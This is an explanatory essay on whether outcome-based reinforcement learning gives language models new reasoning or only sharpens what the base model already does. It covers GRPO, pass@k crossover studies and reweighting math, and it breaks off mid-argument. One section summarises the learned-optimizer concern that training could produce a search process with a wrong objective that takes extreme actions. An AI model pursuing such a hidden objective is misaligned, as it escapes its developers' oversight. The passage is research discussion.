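# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning create new search in language models, or sharpen what the base model already does?

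## Outcome-based reinforcement learning and what would count as new search

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Many add mid-training, a late stretch of pretraining on selected data, often mathematics, code and written reasoning. The result is the base model. It can continue almost any document, including a mathematics problem, though its first attempt at a hard problem is often wrong.

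Outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome-based RL) is one way to make a base model better at such problems. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The method uses no demonstrations of how to reason. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When they apply it directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning the model on worked reasoning, they call it zero-RL.

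Outcome-based reinforcement learning can produce large gains. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a zero-RL run by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The run raised average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about how training produces such gains. Some hold that it adds ways of solving problems that the base model lacked. Others hold that the base model could already produce the good solutions, but only rarely, and that training makes them more likely, which is called sharpening.

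### One training step in numbers

The usual algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used again for R1. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that R1 might have influenced almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025, so GRPO is a reasonable example.

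A training step starts from a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is a known integer. The current model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts. A checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code against a set of tests instead. If two of eight rollouts end in the right answer, the group's average reward is 2/8, or 0.25.

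GRPO turns each reward into a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With two successes in eight, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact sizes depend on a convention. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54, so the signs stay the same. Groups with a different mix of correct and wrong rollouts get quite different weights.

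| Correct rollouts in a group of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rollout gets the strongest push upwards when it is the only success, and the strongest push downwards when it is the only failure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. At the two ends of the table, where all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal in that step.

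The update then adjusts the network's parameters to increase a training objective. For each rollout, the objective multiplies the advantage by a ratio, which is the probability of that text under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective increases when the ratio rises for rollouts with positive advantage or falls for those with negative advantage. Clipping and a separate penalty limit how far the model moves. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio leaves a set band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours. The penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a false start in a successful response is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

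An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, adds in its supplement that predicting the reward is especially hard for long reasoning, where the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

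The rewards in both papers are not strictly outcome-based. *DeepSeekMath* scored rollouts with a learned reward model, whereas R1-Zero, the model from the zero-RL run, got its rewards from fixed rules that weighted correctness and response format equally.

In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, over 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million responses, but the run made only 1.6 passes through the data, so a typical question got 16 or 32 responses in total. A solution that appears once in a thousand responses to one question would probably never earn a reward, though a rare habit of reasoning that helps on many questions would have had plenty of chances to earn one. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty for drifting from that copy slowed the drift without tying the final model to the original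 one.

The rollouts come from the current model, which changes during training. *DeepSeekMath* tested how much this matters with a simpler method, fine-tuning on correct responses only. Responses sampled once from the starting model worked about as well early on as new responses sampled from the model during training, but clearly worse later. Training can therefore use responses that the starting model would rarely have written. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far this process can take the model.

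### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers sample many responses to each problem because a single-attempt score cannot distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it one time in fifty. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard way to estimate it. The paper's model, Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

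To estimate pass@k for one problem, draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the proportion of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct response. Take the group above, with n = 8 and c = 2, and ask for pass@4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four rollouts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, about 0.79. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

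Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is biased low. Errors in the estimated p do not cancel because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p. With an observed rate of 0.25 and k = 4, the formula gives about 0.68.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or concentrates the token probabilities. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which help when only one has to succeed. Pass@k also assumes a perfect way to identify the correct attempt, which a user without an answer key does not have.

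Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended pass@k from code to other checkable tasks and used it to estimate which problems a model can potentially solve. Their finding that base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k shaped the current dispute.

### What "new" can mean

Someone who calls a model's reasoning new may mean that the base model would practically never have written it. The word "practically" is needed because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite response therefore has some positive probability from the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that standard training cannot extend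 a model's exact support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. That is true, but with an untruncated softmax it is nearly trivial, because the set already contains every finite response.

The useful concept is effective support, the set of responses that a model produces with more than negligible probability. The threshold for "negligible" is a choice that depends on how many samples one can draw. If a correct solution has probability s on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1/1,000, that is 1.6% with the 16 rollouts of an R1-Zero training step, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore concludes that finite sampling cannot distinguish a response of zero probability from one of very small probability.

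A base model is extremely unlikely to write any particular thousand-token response, even an ordinary one. A claim about new responses therefore has to be about a kind of response, such as a line of proof or a strategy, and someone has to decide which responses belong to the same kind.

**Newly solved problems.** An easier test is whether the base model solves a given problem by any route within a stated budget. Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all correct responses to a question and apply the threshold to the total. They compare the base and trained models question by question, so that gains and losses do not cancel out in an average.

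*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) offers a stricter definition, under which capability expansion requires a problem that the trained model solves and the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget. Hardly any problem would qualify if this is read literally, because an untruncated softmax gives every token some probability. Truncated sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, does create true zeros, but then the boundary depends on the truncation. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of samples even random tokens would produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on budgets such as 128 or 1,024. The definition is workable if capability expansion means success on problems that the base model does not solve at any practical sampling budget.

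Even then, failing every one of a stated number of attempts only puts an upper bound on a model's success rate. After 1,024 failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

If a model can solve a problem only after training, its correct responses must be new, because every correct response to that problem must have been rare before. But a trained model can also produce new responses to problems that its base model could already solve. For example, it might find a short algebraic argument for a problem that the base model could solve by checking cases one by one.

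In the remaining sense, search is new if training gave the network a **new procedure**, meaning a way of computing answers that the base model did not have. Response probabilities and pass@k don't measure this directly, because two models could give the same answers equally often and compute them differently. A large rise in the number of solved problems could also come from a modest change, such as a stronger tendency to recheck arithmetic, using mechanisms the base model already had.

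Qu's framework separates the component skills of a solution from the ability to combine them. A model may carry out every component reliably and still never assemble a complete solution. If training then makes the complete solution reachable, Qu counts that as more than sharpening, even though the model already had every component skill. Someone who reserves "new" for the component skills themselves would disagree, and no experiment would settle this difference in definition.

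Researchers in this dispute often mean different things by "new". Yue and colleagues argue that current training yields no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, citing which problems the models solve at large k and how likely the base model is to produce the trained model's responses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion with a claim about how solutions are assembled, arguing that training on solvable sub-tasks builds complex reasoning paths the base model lacked.

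DeepSeek's main paper describes self-reflection and verification as emerging during training, and illustrates this with a much-quoted "aha moment". The supplement says that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data already contained a good deal of reasoning, and that the base model could generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. These accounts are compatible if the main paper is about what the trained model habitually writes and the supplement is about where that material came from.

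Some of the disagreement is over what gets credit for a new capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create one, but credits a larger system in which search, interaction or new information brings up solutions that ordinary sampling hardly reached. Qu goes further and argues that the question has no answer independent of the state of the base model. That seems right, and it means that two careful experiments on different base models can reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken.

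### Search and learned optimizers

Search means generating candidate steps or solutions, evaluating them, and continuing from the better ones. A chess program does this when it considers moves, scores the resulting positions and looks deeper into the promising ones. Search can happen in several places around a language model. The training algorithm searches over settings of the network's parameters. An engineer can use the model to search by sampling a hundred responses and keeping one that passes the tests. The model can also search in writing within a single rollout, by trying a substitution, checking it, and going back to try another when it fails. Finally, the network might compare options internally before it emits a token. The question of whether training creates new search is about these last two kinds.

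A learned optimizer is something narrower. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer; "learned optimizer" means the same thing. The objective it uses is its mesa-objective. (Their "base optimizer" is the training algorithm and has nothing to do with a base model.)

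The definition depends on internal structure, not results. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search. The people who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a rollout that tries three factorizations and keeps the one that works shows search on the page, but this alone does not make the network a learned optimizer. The network would also have to represent a standard and select by it, rather than reproduce the way worked solutions tend to read. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one because so little can be read off a network's internals. They also leave open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

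"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons to worry about learned optimizers. Training might produce a powerful search process that the programmers never intended, and it might take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. Or the programmers might be content to have an optimizer but get one with the wrong objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red could learn to seek either doors or red things. Both objectives earn the same reward in training, so the difference shows only when the agent meets a blue door.

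The source of a reasoning model's search matters to anyone with these worries. If outcome-based RL only sharpens, then any search the trained model performs was already present in the base model, where researchers can look for it before they apply the reward. If RL builds new search procedures, researchers who examine the base model would miss them, and a reward that checks only final answers would have selected them without determining what they search for. The two cases are not fully separate, because Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training by small improvements can reach an optimizer only if performance keeps roughly rising along the way. By that argument, a base model that already has pieces of a search procedure starts partway there.

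## The case that training only sharpens the base model

People who hold the sharpening view accept that outcome-based RL produces more correct answers, but they think the base model could already have produced them. Yue and colleagues picture the responses a model could write to a problem as branches of a tree, most of which it will hardly ever follow. They argue that outcome-based RL makes the rewarded branches more likely and adds no new ones, so the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts stays the same or shrinks.

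Yue and colleagues contrasted this with AlphaGo in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award. The Go program's famous 37th move was a strategy it had discovered on its own. If reinforcement learning had done the same for language models, a trained model should solve problems that its base model keeps failing, but they found very few such problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the lead author as saying "it doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve".

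DeepSeek's researchers had already observed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that reinforcement learning improved single attempts without a matching improvement in pass@k. They had tested one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks, so it was unclear how general the pattern was.

### How a better model can fall behind

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each with probability 0.05 per attempt. The trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Then pass@k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for the base model and (1 − 0.1ᵏ)/2 for the trained model.

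| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model gets nine times the base model's score. With more attempts, its score levels off at 0.5 because it never solves the second problem, and the base model overtakes it at k = 14.

A crossing like this means that the trained model can solve fewer problems overall, but it may still solve some that the base model can't. If training adds one solvable problem and removes two, for example, the base model still solves more. Checking for such gains requires evidence about which problems each model solves, in addition to the curves.

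### The crossover experiments

Yue and colleagues mostly compared published models with the models that their developers had started from. (In the names below, 7B means seven billion parameters.)

| Task | Starting model | RL-trained version | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B; Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo models | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
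| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B; DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | CodeR1-Zero | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model after RL on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics rows are zero-RL, meaning that RL was applied directly to a base model. The coding models, for instance, had already been fine-tuned, so their rows compare a fine-tuned model with the same model after RL.

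Yue and colleagues sampled from both models in each pair at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They gave both models the same prompt, without the few solved examples that often help base models, and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 responses per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AIME and AMC.

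In the mathematics comparisons, the trained model led at small k (few attempts per problem), but the base model overtook it within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at small k, but they also lost their lead as k increased. The results for code and images followed the same pattern.

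AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with 1,024 attempts may guess one correctly. To check, Yue and colleagues read the successful responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass every test. Simple guessing therefore does not account for the crossover, though pass@k has faced other objections.

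Still, a response counted as correct can contain mistakes. Yue and colleagues print one in which the 7B base model has to find how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, starts again twice and reaches the right answer, 73. But its last attempt takes the sum of the four ownership totals to be 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the overlaps to be 805 instead of 905. The method is right, but the answer is correct only because these two errors happen to cancel.

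### Longer training and other algorithms

Published models differ in data and settings, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They trained on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and held back 821 for testing. They ran six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and extended the GRPO run.

| Model | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
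|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

During GRPO training, the model became more reliable on its training problems but solved fewer of them within 256 attempts. Its pass@1 rose from 9.9% in the base model to 26.1% at step 150 and 42.5% at step 450, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and then 64.3%.

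Over the same 300 steps, however, pass@1 on the held-back problems rose by only about 3 points, so most of the later improvement was specific to the training set. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps come to about 29 passes through 2,000 problems, compared with 1.6 passes in the R1-Zero run. Repeating a small training set so often may have caused some of the lost coverage, and a run with plenty of fresh problems might lose less.

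The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues define the "sampling efficiency gap" as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. Calculated from the table, the gap on the held-back problems ranges from 41 points for RLOO to 45 for ReMax. So even if the base model sets the upper limit on performance, the models trained with all six algorithms remain far below it.

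The table also weakens the claim that base models always outperform trained models at large k. On MATH500, all six algorithms finished slightly above the base model at k = 256, except in the longer GRPO runs. On the held-back problems, three finished above it and three below. These differences are only a handful of problems. The safer reading is that pass@256 hardly changed while pass@1 more than doubled, and that the narrowing came with longer training. This still supports a weaker version of the sharpening claim.

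Two changes to the training settings did not fix the trained model's weaker results at large k. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved those results slightly, but the base model still overtook it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, made pass@128 much lower.

A trained model might lose to the base model at large k only because its attempts resemble one another. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the entropy of a model's token choices usually falls during RL. To test this explanation, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC, a temperature of 0.9 raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model did slightly better but still fell short of the base model, so they concluded that lower entropy explains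 only part of the loss.

This control equalizes variety among tokens, but not necessarily among answers. Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-32B had higher average token entropy than its reference model (0.29 against 0.18) but much lower entropy in its final answers (0.61 against 1.61). A model can vary its wording and still keep arriving at the same answer, so matching token entropy does not determine how much of the crossover comes from repeated answers.

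### Tracing the trained model's answers to the base model

If training only sharpens the base model, the trained model should solve only problems that the base model sometimes solved. Yue and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The paper first plots how often the base and trained models solved each Minerva problem. After training, fewer problems had low success rates, such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had rates near 1. The number of problems the model never solved also went up. The average improved because the model became reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

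They then listed the problems that each 7B model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. A model can miss a problem by chance if it solves it only rarely, but chance alone should produce gains about as often as losses. Across the two benchmarks, there were eight losses and one gain.

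The third check used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1.25 means the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of 0.8. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, drew 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and measured the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the base model gave their tokens relatively high probability.

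This is the weakest of the three checks, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because perplexity is averaged over the whole response, so a single improbable step can have little effect on it. Consider a response of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.25. If the ten tokens containing the decisive idea each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.34, yet the base model would write those exact ten tokens about once in 10³⁰ tries from that point. Low perplexity therefore shows that a response's style is typical of the base model, but not that the base model would have found the idea.

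### Distillation as the contrast case

Distillation trains a model on responses written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models derived from it, one trained by RL (Oat-Zero) and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k tested, but the RL-trained model's did not.

The distillation result rules out two mundane explanations for why RL fails to raise pass@k at large k. It shows that a 7B network has the capacity to do more than the base model can, and that pass@k at large k can detect the improvement. On the sharpening view, distillation succeeds because it trains the model on reasoning from outside, while RL trains it only on its own responses.

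However, the teacher in this comparison, R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The student gained abilities that were new to it, but this doesn't show whether R1 learned its methods during RL or inherited them from its own much larger base model.

The two descendants also had different training data. Wu and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison, using one base model (again Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and one dataset of mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on written solutions and trained another with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks. DAPO reduced it on four and increased it by one or two problems on each of the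 other two, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

### Counting what training kept, lost and gained

Wu and colleagues extended the problem-by-problem comparison to thousands of questions and drew many more responses per question. They sorted the questions by whether only the model before RL, only the model after RL, both or neither produced at least one correct response. For the 1.5B and 7B models, they drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics question and up to 2,048 per question on science, code, factual knowledge and logic. They mainly studied ProRL, which Nvidia researchers trained for unusually long to try to expand what the model could solve.

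| Trained model | Solved before and after | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
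| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 responses) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The second version of ProRL kept 93% of what its starting model could solve and lost between three and four questions for each one it gained. The 14B models had such a small net loss that their totals could fairly be called unchanged. OLMo-2-1B gained proportionally many more questions than the others. Like most of the models in the table, ProRL started from a model already distilled from R1, so these counts are weaker evidence of what RL can do for an untouched base model.

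The 48 gains are real exceptions to the strict claim that RL adds nothing at a practical budget, and 39 of them lie outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues also found three puzzle tasks on which ProRL (version 1) kept its lead up to the largest budget they tried. More often, the lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

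A workshop paper, *On the Limits of RLVR*, makes a stronger claim. It offers a proof that such training mostly preserves the base model's support, the set of responses with nonzero probability, and so restricts the discovery of solutions outside it. But exact support already includes every finite response, so a proof about support cannot by itself establish which problems a model will solve in a thousand attempts, and the counts of solved problems are more informative on that.

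Two other tests support Wu and colleagues' finding, but both have limitations. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports results from sampling 256 responses per question from a 1.5B and a 3B model before and after RL. The trained models did better at small k, but the gap closed as k grew, with no meaningful gain at k = 256. However, the base models already scored 97.2% and 95.8% on MATH500 at k = 256, so they had almost no room to improve. *MATH-Beyond* avoids that ceiling by using high-school-level problems chosen because common open models of up to 8B parameters fail them even with heavy sampling. ProRL and another RL-trained 1.5B model did poorly on these problems with 1,024 attempts. This is a hard test for 1.5B models, since models five times their size had failed the same problems.

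### How far the claim reaches

Some results suggest that training does more than sharpen the base model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its 7B model beat its starting model by about 10% on LiveCodeBench v6 with any number of attempts up to 1,024. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models on the same benchmark with 2,048 attempts and got 63.4% after RL, compared with 64.1% before. Doubling the attempts once should not erase a gap that stayed constant from 1 attempt to 1,024, so the two evaluations probably used different settings, and it is hard to say which to trust.

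The AceReason developers had also named four AIME 2024 problems that their model solved within 64 attempts but its starting model did not. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. The fourth counts as a problem the starting model could already solve only if 5,120 attempts is a practical number.

Results also vary with the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares pass@256 before and after ordinary outcome-based RL for four models on three benchmarks. Pass@256 rose in five of the twelve comparisons, fell in five and stayed level in two. On AIME 2024, it fell 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, or four problems out of 30, and rose by the same amount for the newer Qwen3-8B. With a curriculum, which changes the problems during training, pass@256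 rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Narrowing is therefore common under standard recipes, but it is not inevitable with outcome-based RL.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 32B parameters or fewer. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues reported that their conclusion also held for Magistral Medium, a much more capable model that Mistral trained from Mistral Medium 3 using only reinforcement learning. They called this experiment preliminary, and a single model from June 2025 is weak evidence that the claim holds for the largest training runs since then.

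On their project page, Yue and colleagues address whether they claim that RL cannot take reasoning beyond the base model. They answer that they are "not making such a strong claim", which is more cautious than the sentence quoted in the press. They limit their claim to current methods, mostly those in open-source work, and do not rule out that larger models and more data would change the result.

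Their explanation for the limit also suggests that larger training runs might sometimes overcome it. If the base model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, they argue, a run with millions of samples might find and reinforce it, but at one in ten billion it almost certainly will not. They therefore call for larger runs, better ways of exploring, and training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns and can use what it observes. In the experiments described here, the model mostly wrote one response, received one verdict and had no chance to revise.

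## How reweighting alone could produce the gains

When outcome-based RL includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, the known optimum of its objective is the base model's distribution with extra weight on the rewarded responses. This makes it possible to calculate how large a gain could come from reweighting alone. The same calculation shows that reweighting, done perfectly, would not make a trained model stop solving problems that its base model could solve.

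### The optimum of reward minus a penalty

For a single problem, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model writes response y, π(y) the probability that the trained model writes it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained distribution has moved from the base one, and β sets the price of moving. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Define

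π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best π is therefore π*.

Now let the reward be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the base model's success rate. The optimum multiplies the weight of every correct response by exp(1/β), so the new success rate is

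p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

This reweighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). If 1/β = 5, the multiplier is about 148. A base success rate of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1.5 to 1, a success rate of about 60%. An engineer could get the same distribution without any training by sampling from the base model and keeping every correct response and a random 0.67% of the wrong ones. In this example, filtering the base model's responses is enough to produce what looks like a large gain in ability.

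Reweighting cannot raise a success rate of zero, and it leaves a tiny one tiny. A solution that the base model writes once in ten billion attempts would still appear only about once in 67 million if reweighting made it 150 times more likely.

The optimum fits the sharpening view's account of single-attempt gains, but not the crossover at large k. It raises the success rate on every problem where that rate was between 0 and 1, so pass@k would rise or stay level at every k. It also keeps the proportions among correct responses the same. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between real training and this optimum.

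### Training without the penalty

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO without a KL penalty as common practice. Without the penalty, a model that always writes the same correct response gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over fifty different correct responses, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

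Policy-gradient training tends to favour solutions that are already common. Suppose a model writes correct solution A with probability 0.3, correct solution B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. If we simplify by giving each response its own adjustable score, a basic policy-gradient step changes each score on average in proportion to π(y) × (r(y) − average reward). With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average reward is 0.4, so the changes are proportional to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. Both solutions earn the same reward, but A's score rises more because A comes up more often, so the ratio between their probabilities grows beyond 3 to 1. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) cites earlier work showing that GRPO favours responses the base model already ranks highly.

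Reweighting can lower a model's entropy. Wu and colleagues cite reports that token entropy falls sharply early in training. In their own tests, the entropy of final answers was lower after RL in every comparison. For ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Some of that fall is desirable, since a more accurate model should give fewer different answers.

Reweighting does harm when the model stops producing solutions that other problems require. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model for 300 steps with DAPO and compared it with its starting point on OlympiadBench, using 256 samples per problem. At step 30, the model solved 13 problems that the starting model had not, but failed 22 that the starting model had solved. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61.

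Sampling also limits training, because a group with no correct rollout gives no correctness signal. If the success rate on a problem is 0.1%, a group of eight contains at least one correct rollout with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Training would need to sample about 125 groups for that problem, on average, to get one with a success. At a success rate of 10%, 57% of groups contain a success. Most of the correctness signal therefore comes from problems the model already solves fairly often, with or without a KL penalty.

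### Why a low success rate is not a ceiling

Both arguments treat each problem separately. The derivation assumes that training can set the distribution for one problem without affecting any other, and the sampling argument counts only successes on the problem in question. But a network uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update from training on one changes its behaviour on the rest.

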